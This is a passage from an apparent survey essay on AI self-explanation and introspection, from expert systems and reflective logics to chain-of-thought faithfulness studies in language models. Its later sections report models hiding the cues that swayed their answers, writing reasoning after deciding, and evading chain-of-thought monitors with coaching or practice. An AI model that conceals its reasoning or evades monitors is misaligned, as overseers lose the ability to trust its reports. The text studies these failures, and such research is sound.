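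*Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) calls the two results the line of reasoning and the line of explanation. The explainer takes parts of the program's reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them. If the actual method is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute an easier one that reaches the same solution. Wick saw this as closer to how human experts explain themselves, since they remember only part of what they did and fill in the rest from other knowledge, such as textbooks. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had documented this habit in ordinary people in 1977. Wick also hoped that a separate explainer might find mistakes in the original reasoning, as people sometimes do when they describe a plan to a colleague.

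A German system called RIETO went further and didn't use the trace at all. It explained plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. If a user asked why a plan called for a cutting insert of size 15, RIETO searched its knowledge for statements that applied to the case and supported that choice, whether or not the planner had used them. It might answer that a square insert of this size suits cuts of medium thickness, and name the textbook the advice came from.

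Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, ask whether such an explanation deceives the user. They accept the objection for developers, who need to know what the program did to check that it works. But they argue that a user of the plan mainly needs to know whether the plan is good. On this view, an explanation misleads the user if it supports a solution far from the best one, and whether it matches the planner's reasoning matters less. RIETO could examine one choice at a time and use knowledge that the planner had ignored to save time, so Kühn and Birk thought it reasonable to expect RIETO's assessments to be better than the planner's.

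They didn't test this expectation, and since both programs relied on the same knowledge base, an error there could make both wrong. But their defence is more convincing because RIETO reported when its knowledge didn't support the planner's choice, and listed arguments for an alternative. This makes its explanation a kind of second opinion. An explainer that always finds an argument for the answer it receives can't provide one, because it would produce an argument for a bad answer too.

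Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, took the opposite position and put fidelity first in their list of requirements. They argued that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. A faithful explanation can still leave out much of the reasoning trace. Their own system chose different facts and wording depending on what the user already knew, but it took its material from the same knowledge that the expert system used to solve problems.

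### Faithfulness and justification

These researchers disagreed partly because an explanation can do two jobs. It can describe the process that produced the answer, and it can justify the answer by giving sound reasons to accept it. A self-report of this kind is accurate, or faithful, if it describes the process correctly.

Suppose MYCIN rules out tetracycline for a six-year-old. One explanation is that the program has a rule against prescribing the drug to patients under eight. That is faithful to its reasoning, but it gives a doctor no medical reason to agree. A much better justification is that the drug could permanently discolour the child's teeth, but MYCIN did not use that fact to reach its decision.

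If a nine-year-old's teeth are developing unusually late, a doctor who had heard only the second explanation would expect MYCIN to avoid tetracycline again. But MYCIN would not rule it out, because the child is over eight. The faithful explanation would let the doctor predict this correctly, while the justification helps the doctor notice that it is a mistake. In an emergency where tetracycline is the only effective drug, the justification also helps the doctor decide that saving the child's life is worth discolouring the teeth.

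A reader can check some justifications without knowing how the conclusion was reached. For example, a mathematical proof is valid if its steps are valid, however its author came up with the idea. Such a justification may be enough for a user deciding whether to accept one answer. But predicting how the system will behave in other cases, or whether it would have answered differently if a customer had been a woman, requires a faithful explanation, one that describes the reasoning that produced the answer.

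An explanation can also be useful when it is false and doesn't describe the system's reasoning. Clancey mentions that teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this account, and MYCIN didn't use it, but it remained a good way to remember the rule. People can find an explanation memorable and satisfying for reasons that have little to do with its truth.

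### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, used it to trace which internal patterns led to an answer, and tested some of the connections by altering the patterns.

When the model added 36 and 59, two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the approximate size of the sum. The other determined that the sum ended in 5, because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

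This explanation justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps can confirm that it is 95. But it isn't faithful to the computation that the researchers traced. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do arithmetic and to explain it in different ways. Its training text contained many human descriptions of carrying the 1, while training adjusted its parameters toward whatever internal method gave correct answers.

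The model's explanation resembles the output of Wick's explainer, which could replace a complicated method with a more familiar one. Wick knew about the substitution and could decide when to allow it, whereas a person who asks a language model for its method gets no sign that the model has described a different one.

This example involves one small model and a sum it could do without writing anything down, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. It shows that a model can give the wrong method for a correct answer, but not how often this happens. The model also explained its method only after answering, so the example doesn't show whether a chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer, is more faithful.

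### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Researchers usually can't trace the whole computation behind a chain of thought, but they can add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that cued a particular answer. Some prompts included several worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed these cues, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answer on other grounds. Of 426 such explanations reviewed, only one mentioned the cue. Unlike RIETO, the models did not criticise the answers they were explaining.

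Those models had little or no special training in long reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were social, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Others placed the answer in the question's hidden data or offered it as information obtained without authorisation. When a model chose the suggested option only with the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. They also adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

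On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer on average than those that did, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

The newest results show how much such figures depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several families and scored their responses in two ways. The models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of cases when Claude Sonnet was the judge, and in 82.6% when the scoring combined keyword patterns with other language models. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. One possible reason is that a keyword search may count a model as admitting that the user's opinion influenced it when the model only repeats that opinion.

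Both figures are much higher than Chen and colleagues' averages, but the models and scoring methods differ, so the increase doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful. The comparison between types of hint within *Lie to Me* is more reliable. In every model family, models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for users, who are more likely to mention their own opinion in an ordinary conversation than to give a model stolen answers.

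The study also found that models sometimes acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this difference in open-weight models by comparing the hint-related words in the two texts. Only a reader who can see the reasoning can correct for such an omission. If neither text mentions the hint, a reader has to find its influence another way, such as by asking the question again without the hint.

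These experiments test a narrow form of faithfulness. The researchers introduce one cause of the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. A model can pass this test and still misdescribe everything else it did, or fail after describing several real steps correctly because it left out the one that decided its answer.

There is more direct evidence that some of the reasoning text has little to do with reaching the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 experiment called "Reasoning Theater", in which researchers used models' activations to predict the models' final answers. Some models had reached an answer early but kept writing reasoning as though they had not.

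### When the written steps do the work

A chain of thought can be part of the computation, because every token becomes input for the tokens after it. MYCIN's history tree, by contrast, recorded reasoning that took place elsewhere.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and describes 200 swaps. The position after each swap depends on the position before it. A model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, so it may not be able to follow all the swaps before it starts to answer. If it writes down the position after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. Each step starts from the words written in the previous one, so "now under cup 4" is part of the reasoning rather than a description of an earlier thought.

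Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the text. If they replace "cup 4" with "cup 2" halfway through and the final answer changes to match, the answer depends on the written steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The model's answer with a chain of thought differed from its answer without one more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

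The hint experiments fit this pattern. A model doesn't need to write anything down to be influenced by a professor's preference for option A. In 2025, the evaluation group METR repeated this type of experiment with clues that required more reasoning. When the clues were too complex to use without a chain of thought, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used them.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that year in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish chains of thought that rationalise an answer from those that compute it. When a task was hard enough to require written steps, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor, another program that read the steps. They could hide it only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated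 practice against the monitor.

So even if a model rarely mentions simple hints, its chain of thought may still be useful for detecting a complicated plan. When a model needs to write out a difficult calculation, the steps it writes may be the ones it actually used, but it may still leave out the remark that persuaded it to choose that method and give a false reason instead.

A model may need the extra tokens in a chain of thought without needing their meaning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed this by training small models to solve certain artificial problems using a row of meaningless dots, which gave the models room for additional computation. The models couldn't solve these problems when they had to answer immediately. The training was difficult and needed specially designed data, so ordinary models don't necessarily do this. Still, a gain in accuracy from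 a chain of thought isn't enough to show that the words describe the computation, and changing the words is a better test.

How much written reasoning a task requires also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning than smaller ones. One model may need a chain of thought to reach an answer that a stronger successor can reach without it, even if both write the same text. Before treating a chain of thought as an explanation, a developer can check whether the current model gets the same answer without it. If so, the written steps may still soundly justify the answer, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model reached it.

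## How much of itself a system can read

A system can describe its own reasoning accurately only if it can read enough of that reasoning. The designers of the older systems decided in advance how much a system could read. Logicians could define an agent that knew all its own beliefs, but the designers of programming languages and cognitive architectures had to build a channel from the running process to the component that described it, and choose what information the channel would carry.

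### Perfect introspection in logic

In the early 1980s Robert Moore, at the research institute SRI International, developed autoepistemic logic to model an ideally rational agent that reflects on its own beliefs. Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, present it alongside related work by Kurt Konolige and David Israel. Let T be the set of everything the agent believes, and let LP mean "I believe P". T has to contain every logical consequence of its members. It also has to satisfy two principles, which Moore took from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker:

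- Positive introspection: if P ∈ T, then LP ∈ T. An agent that believes P believes that it believes P.
- Negative introspection: if P ∉ T, then ¬LP ∈ T. An agent that does not believe P believes that it does not.

If such an agent is consistent, it can't be wrong about its own beliefs. If T contained LP but not P, negative introspection would add ¬LP, making T inconsistent. The agent's self-reports are also grounded in its actual beliefs, because the logic counts LP as true exactly when P is in T. Moore proved that the agent's beliefs about the world determine all its beliefs about its own beliefs.

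Moore's example of this kind of reasoning is the belief that he has no older brother. Nobody told him so, and he didn't work it out from evidence. He believes that if he had an older brother, he would know. He finds no belief that he has one, so he infers from its absence that he doesn't. With B for "I have an older brother", he starts from B → LB, gets ¬LB by negative introspection, and concludes ¬B.

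Negative introspection is much harder than positive introspection. An agent that has just concluded P can immediately add LP, but to add ¬LP, it has to establish that P doesn't follow from anything it believes. *Introspective Belief* (Konolige 1992) illustrates the difficulty with two premises. The agent believes that the keys are in the car or the kitchen (p ∨ q), and that if it doesn't believe they are in the car, they are in the kitchen (¬Lp → q). Nothing supports p, so the agent ought to conclude ¬Lp and then q. But before it can safely conclude ¬Lp, it has to rule out every line of reasoning that might lead to p, including any that starts from ¬Lp. Konolige's solution is to assume a set of non-beliefs, draw all the conclusions, and then check that the assumptions still hold.

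Some premises make this check fail whatever the agent assumes. In another of Konolige's examples, an agent believes that the office copier is broken, and that if it has no belief that the repairman has arrived, the copier must be working. These premises imply that the agent believes the repairman has arrived, but they give no support for his arrival, so no set of beliefs based on them alone meets all the conditions. One fix is to add the premise that if the agent believes the repairman has arrived, he has. The agent then concludes that he has arrived, but its only evidence is its own assumed belief.

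Other premises allow more than one set of beliefs. An agent that starts with only ¬LP → Q and ¬LQ → P can consistently believe P without believing Q, or believe Q without believing P. It would describe its beliefs correctly in either case.

### Agents with limited time

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal agent has unlimited time and memory, which no finite agent has. They regard it as a standard that rational agents should approach as their resources grow.

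In the same volume, Konolige explains the problem with using this ideal to describe real agents. In his example, two programs are about to play chess, and one asks the other whether it knows the rules, which it does. Chess is finite, so the rules determine whether White can force a win. If an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, the second program must already know whether White can, and the two agree that there is no reason to play. In fact, neither program could carry out the enormous search needed to find out.

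The example suggests that "I don't know whether White can force a win" has two meanings. It may mean that the program hasn't reached an answer, which it can check by looking through its stored conclusions. Or it may mean that the program's beliefs don't settle the question. The second claim would be false, but the program could discover this only through the search it can't perform.

Konolige replaced the ideal agent with one that has a list of basic beliefs and a possibly incomplete set of inference rules. The agent believes only what it can derive with those rules. It may miss a conclusion because it runs out of time or lacks a rule, like a student who can't solve x + a = b without having learned to subtract the same amount from both sides. It may also wrongly set aside a relevant belief. If the agent reports that it doesn't know something, any of these could be the cause, and the report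 alone isn't enough to tell which.

*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) takes another approach, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) gives a precise version, in which an agent knows a statement only if the statement is true in every situation the agent considers possible and is on a list of statements the agent is aware of. Neither introspection principle holds in general under this definition. If the list contains "it is raining" but not "I know it is raining", the agent can know that it is raining without knowing that it knows. If the list leaves out "I don't know whether the shop is open", the agent can fail to know whether the shop is open without knowing that it doesn't know.

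Halpern and Pucella also discuss a definition of knowledge based on an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each question. The agent knows a statement if the algorithm answers "yes", and "?" means the algorithm couldn't work out an answer. Whether such an agent knows what it knows depends on the algorithm.

Israel rejected both principles, partly because people often have beliefs they don't recognise. He proposed a weaker rule, Bp → ¬B¬Bp, where B means "the agent believes". An agent that believes p may have no opinion about whether it believes p, but it must not believe that it doesn't. Israel wanted to prevent false beliefs about oneself rather than guarantee many true ones. The rule only partly achieves this, because an agent can still think it has a belief that it lacks.

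Negative introspection is practical when it concerns only the present moment. In *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, the agent has a finite set of beliefs that changes from step to step, so it never has to hold all the consequences of its beliefs at once. It can search this set to check whether it currently believes P. ALFRED's report that it didn't know the word "Metro" came from a similar search. Such a report is reliable when made but may be out of date by the next step, if the agent has since derived P. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, likewise bases an agent's reasoning about its own beliefs on a computable notion of knowing.

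### Causal connection in 3-Lisp

A logical agent's self-description can be made correct by definition, but a running program needs a mechanism to keep its self-description correct. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, argues that a program able to reason about itself needs a self-description causally connected to it in both directions. When the program's state changes, the description has to change, and when the program edits the description, its state has to change to match. Smith compares this to a magic kingdom where a cake automatically yields its recipe and a recipe automatically yields its cake.

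A canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong needs a description of what they were doing when the canoe tipped over, and what they learn has to affect how they paddle afterwards. Smith points out that a general description of themselves would be useless. A chatbot's statement that it is a transformer is this kind of general description, because it doesn't describe what the model was doing when it made a particular mistake.

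Programmers had long been able to write a Lisp interpreter in Lisp, which was in effect a description of how the language works, but it was not connected to the state of the running program. Smith's 3-Lisp added that connection. At any point, a 3-Lisp program can obtain its environment, which records the value of each variable, and its continuation, which represents what remains to be done after the current step.

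Suppose a program is working through 1,000 customer records and finds that record 512 is damaged. It can call a special procedure that reads the environment, finds the counter at 512, changes it to 513 and resumes the work. The program skips the damaged record because the environment controls the counter as well as describing it.

The special procedure runs one level up, as part of the process that runs the program. Another process runs that one, and so on, in a tower that is infinite in principle, though Smith worked out how to implement it on a finite machine. The separate levels also solve a problem with debugging tools. Code that examines a program from inside can disturb the variables it is examining, and programmers who wrote such tools had to take great care to prevent this.

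Debuggers are a more familiar example of causal connection. When a programmer pauses a program, a debugger can display the program's stack frames, the records the computer uses to track unfinished procedures. Smith notes that these records are always available and always true, because the computer runs the program from them. If one contained the wrong number, the program would use the wrong number too. MYCIN's description of its rule interpreter was written separately, so it could differ from what the interpreter actually did.

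A program in 3-Lisp can read only what its built-in theory of itself describes, mainly variables and pending steps. It could report the value of a counter with complete accuracy but be unable to tell whether its final answer was likely to be right. Somebody would have to give it a different theory of itself to estimate that, and nothing equivalent to the stack frame would keep that estimate accurate.

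### Restricted access in Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R give an agent much less access to its own workings. Both fit the Common Model of Cognition, which summarises what several architectures have in common. Working memory holds the agent's goals and its understanding of the current situation. Declarative memory stores facts, and procedural memory stores knowledge about which actions to take. On each cycle, procedural memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory.

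The agent can retrieve a fact into working memory and reason about it, but it can only observe the effects of the procedures that drive its behaviour. Similarly, a fast typist who is asked where a letter is on the keyboard may have to move their fingers to find out.

Laird and colleagues keep this restriction in their 2025 proposal to add metacognition to the Common Model. They accept that it rules out "omniscient metareasoning", but it keeps processing efficient and fits neural models of memory. They add information to working memory instead of making the long-term memories directly readable. Each module gets a process-state buffer, which could show that a retrieval failed, how certain a result is, or that an answer seems to be available although the module hasn't found it. An episodic memory lets the agent recall earlier reasoning sequences. The agent can also represent imagined situations,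 marked so that it doesn't confuse them with the real one.

The cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R can already read some information about their own state. When Soar's procedural memory can't select an action, Soar adds a structure called a substate to working memory. ACT-R provides no such information about its procedural memory, although it does provide status information about other modules. Soar also has a separate episodic memory, while ACT-R has a single declarative memory that serves some of the same functions.

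With so little direct access, an agent has to infer much of what it knows about itself. In one of the proposal's examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves the word "tripe", and a buffer indicates that the word is uncommon. The agent searches its episodic memory for an earlier game with that answer and finds none, but the buffer indicates that the word is very familiar. The agent reasons that an uncommon word would be familiar only if it had been an answer before, so it discards "tripe".

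The signals in this example are grounded, but the conclusion could be false, because the agent might know the word from a cookbook. Its statement that "tripe" was an earlier answer would sound like a memory, but it is an inference from two signals.

An agent can also learn about itself without internal access, by watching the results of its actions, listening to other agents or reading about psychology. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's theory of its own thinking may be partly or completely wrong. They illustrate the proposal with worked examples but report no experiments, so the accuracy of such an agent's self-reports remains unknown.

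Practice may leave an agent with less to report. Soar creates substates when it gets stuck, and it gets stuck less often as it learns. At first its reasoning passes through working memory, where episodic memory can record it, but once it has learned a procedure it can act without those steps. This is an inference from Soar's design, but it matches Clancey's experience with doctors, who often couldn't explain the rules they were good at following.

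### What a transformer can read

Laird and colleagues intend their proposal to apply to AI systems with human-like abilities, but they don't discuss transformers. Including a language model in the comparison therefore relies on an inference from how the network works.

| System | What it can read | Channel | Who guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent in autoepistemic logic | Everything it believes and everything it doesn't | None needed | The logician, by definition |
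| 3-Lisp program | Its variables and pending steps | Structures that also control the program | The language designer |
| Soar agent | Working memory, past episodes and reasons for impasses | Substates, buffers and episodic memory | The architecture's designers |
| ACT-R agent | Working memory, with no status information from procedural memory | Module buffers | The architecture's designers |
| Agent in the extended Common Model | Working memory, past episodes and the status of every module | Process-state buffers and episodic memory | Whoever builds it |
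| Language model | Some activations from earlier tokens | Attention | Nobody |

In a transformer, attention lets each layer use what the layer below it computed for every token so far. Information about a language model's earlier internal state can therefore reach a later statement the model makes about that state.

The route is limited because only layers after the one where a pattern forms can read it directly. Suppose a pattern representing doubt forms in layer 50 of a 60-layer model while the model is writing an answer. When the model later writes about how sure it was, it has only layers 51 to 60 in which to read that pattern and turn the doubt into words. A pattern that forms in layer 10 leaves many more layers for this. A pattern that forms in layer 60 can affect later computation only through the token it helps to select.

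The model also can't read its parameters, which never appear among the activations as something to examine. They resemble the procedures in Soar in this respect. The model can learn facts about its parameters, such as how many it has, only from text or from the effects of using them.

Soar's designers wrote the code that records why an impasse occurred. In a language model, training determines which earlier activations attention retrieves and how the model uses them. The model can therefore have access to activations that reflect earlier uncertainty and still produce the words "I was unsure" without relying on them. Researchers can test whether the words depend on those activations by changing the activations and checking whether the words change.

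The connection from self-description back to behavior is also weak in language models. When a 3-Lisp program changes the counter in its self-description to 513, the actual counter becomes 513. If a language model writes "I will now check each step carefully", those words may well make it more careful, but nothing in its design ensures that it will check each step.

### The context window as working memory

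People often compare working memory to a language model's context window, the text the model can take as input at one time. The comparison is partly right. The context window has a limited size and holds the task, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. When a model writes "the ball is now under cup 4", it stores an intermediate result for later steps to use, much as Soar does. For an agent with tools, an error message such as "file not found" works like a process-state buffer, because ordinary software puts the message in the context window when an action fails.

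The comparison fails for the model's own states. Suppose the model gave "cup 4" a probability of 55% and "cup 2" 40%. The context window records only "cup 4", not how close the decision was, though the activations may preserve some trace of the alternative. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, only the answer reached the context window. In Soar, by contrast, the intermediate results of step-by-step reasoning have to pass through working memory.

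Soar's architecture separates imagined situations from the real one in working memory. A language model's context window may contain a story, a plan and a factual report in the same stream of text. Labels and headings can mark which is which, but they are also text, and the model must have learned to interpret text according to them.

Another difference is that Soar's episodic memory stores past contents of its working memory, whereas a language model may have to recompute its activations from the saved text when a user reopens an old conversation. This essentially recreates the earlier states if the model and text are unchanged. But if the developer has replaced the model, the new one computes its own activations for words that its predecessor wrote. If the user asks why it gave an answer last week, it has no access to the states that produced the answer, although the transcript makes the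 answer look like its own. Some chat systems also delete old chains of thought from the context, which removes even the written steps.

Activations resemble Soar's working memory more than the text does in one way, because they hold intermediate results that the text leaves out. But they are unlabelled, and no rule makes a given pattern available to the process that produces the self-report. Developers could make a language model more like Soar by having software write selected facts into the context window, such as the probability of each answer the model considered. Ordinary code would produce these entries, so they would be as dependable as Soar's record of an impasse, but the model might still not use them when describing how sure it had been.

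## Comparing a model's self-knowledge with an outside observer's

A language model that can read some of its own activations may still know no more about itself than an outsider who has watched it work. Testing this requires giving an observer the same evidence and comparing the two. The builders of the older programs had little reason to do this, and seldom did, because they could read the whole program and its trace. The Meta-AQUA experiment, for example, did not check whether a person who saw only the stories and the program's answers could have diagnosed the program's mistakes equally well. Psychologists needed the comparison much earlier because they can't directly inspect the processes that produce a person's behavior.

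### People and strangers who make the same mistake

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain their own judgements by picking a cause that seems plausible, rather than by remembering how they made them. Their explanations will be right when the real cause is an obvious one, but a stranger with the same ideas about cause and effect would be right in those cases too.

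In one of their studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the full extract, and others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. After rating the extract's emotional impact, all the students saw the two descriptions and said how each had affected that impact, or would have affected it if they had read it.

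Neither description made a detectable difference, with average ratings changing by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read the descriptions predicted almost the same pattern of effects. Students who had read the full story were apparently no better informed about these effects than those who guessed.

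The groups' agreement is informative because both were wrong. If the crib had increased the impact, the readers might have known this by introspection while the others guessed it, and the agreement would have shown nothing about how either group reached its answer.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that agreement between subjects and observers is a confounded test. It also argues that demand characteristics, cues about what answer the experimenter expects, could explain the data. A student asked how a passage affected them may assume that it must have had some effect. Both groups in the *Rabbit, Run* study faced this pressure, so it alone could have produced their agreement.

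Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this possibility. They also admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They left open whether people could sometimes report accurately, and suggested that training or an interruption in the middle of a thought might help. On the other side of the debate, *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other evidence.

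### A model that predicts its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a second language model as the observer. They asked the first model to predict, without a chain of thought, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For example, it might have to predict the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

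Before special training, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested all the models on datasets left out of the training.

| Target model | Accuracy in predicting itself | Accuracy of the outside model |
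|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

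In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave. On questions where its answers had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7% of the time. A stored performance profile would have kept describing the old behaviour, so these predictions depended at least partly on the current model.

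Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulated themselves. A model's earlier layers might compute that it would write "Fuji", and its later layers might then extract the second letter. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. A model can't compute a whole review before it produces its first token.

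The models also had no advantage on a more practical task, predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a problem for Binder and colleagues' experiment. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so one may predict the other badly because of those differences, rather than because it lacks inside information. Similarly, a person's twin may predict their taste in music better than a stranger can, without any access to their thoughts.

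They therefore compared 21 open-weight models, some of them nearly identical, and measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. Suppose S₁ is "The cats sleep" and S₂ is "The cats sleeps". The direct measure uses the probabilities the model gives to the sentences as text:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model uses its own sentence probabilities to answer these questions, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than a very similar model's direct preferences.

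One model's prompted answers matched another's direct preferences better when the two models were more alike. After the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's answers had no extra advantage in matching its own preferences. The result was the same when the models had to choose the better next word, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there is no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

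Comparing models that differed only in their random starting point is a weak test by itself, because their direct preferences were nearly the same and self-knowledge could add little. The low agreement within each model is harder to dismiss. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, although the models answered the grammar questions well above chance. They evidently judged grammar in a way that did not closely follow the probabilities they used to produce sentences.

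Song and colleagues gave the models no training in self-prediction, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. Their results conflict less with those of Binder and colleagues than they seem to, because the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted their own behaviour poorly before such training. The similarity objection applies less directly to the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, because that experiment compared the model's predictions with its own earlier behaviour and involved no second model. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

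### What the outsider is allowed to do

The comparison depends on which methods and how much computation the outsider can use. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a model introspects only if its method of learning about an internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone else could read.

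The example responds to an earlier study by Comşa and Shanahan, who counted it as introspection when a model inferred its temperature setting from its own text. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than each other's, and no better than chance.

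Temperature is unusually hard for a model to introspect on. The software applies the setting after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network receives no direct information about it. A model could fail this test and still have access to states inside its layers.

The emphasis on computation also affects how to interpret Binder and colleagues' result. An outsider who can run Llama doesn't need to train GPT-4o to predict it. They can give Llama the phrase about the mountain and read the second letter of its answer, which is more accurate than asking for a prediction and takes about as much computation. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone could run the model. Llama's self-knowledge was privileged only relative to an observer who had examples of its behaviour but no working copy. By this standard, privileged access would be most useful for internal states that an outsider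 could measure only with a computationally intensive analysis of the activations.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection has to establish both privileged access and second-order computation. They use "privileged access" to mean that the model's report depends on internal states in a way the input alone could not reproduce. Second-order computation means that the model produces the report from a representation about another of its states, such as "I got this answer by guessing".

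They first examined a test by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model read short sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried." Ji-An and colleagues labelled each sentence according to how strongly a certain pattern appeared in the model's activations. The model then saw some labelled examples and had to label new sentences. It often succeeded, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

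The labels came from the activations, which depend on the sentences. If the pattern is strong whenever a sentence describes something immoral, the model can learn the labels by recognizing immoral sentences, as any reader could. Singh and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used only the numbers representing the words before any layer had processed them. Given the same number of examples, it matched or beat the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

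Another version used randomly shuffled morality labels to define the pattern, so it no longer corresponded to an obvious feature of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a false claim in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. For example, the prompt might say that the capital of France is Rome, not Paris. The model then had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations had represented each answer. The classifier received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the claim itself.

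| Prediction | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

This comparison was less even, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the models had only 30 in their prompts. It shows that the names are enough to predict the levels, but not that an outside observer with the same 30 examples would have done as well.

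Both experiments show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but not that they lacked it. Singh and colleagues accept this limit. One could also object to the result with shuffled labels. A model might have access to some meaningful states but not to an arbitrary pattern, just as a person can know that they are tired without being able to report the combined activity of an arbitrary set of brain cells.

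Their argument for requiring second-order computation has four steps:

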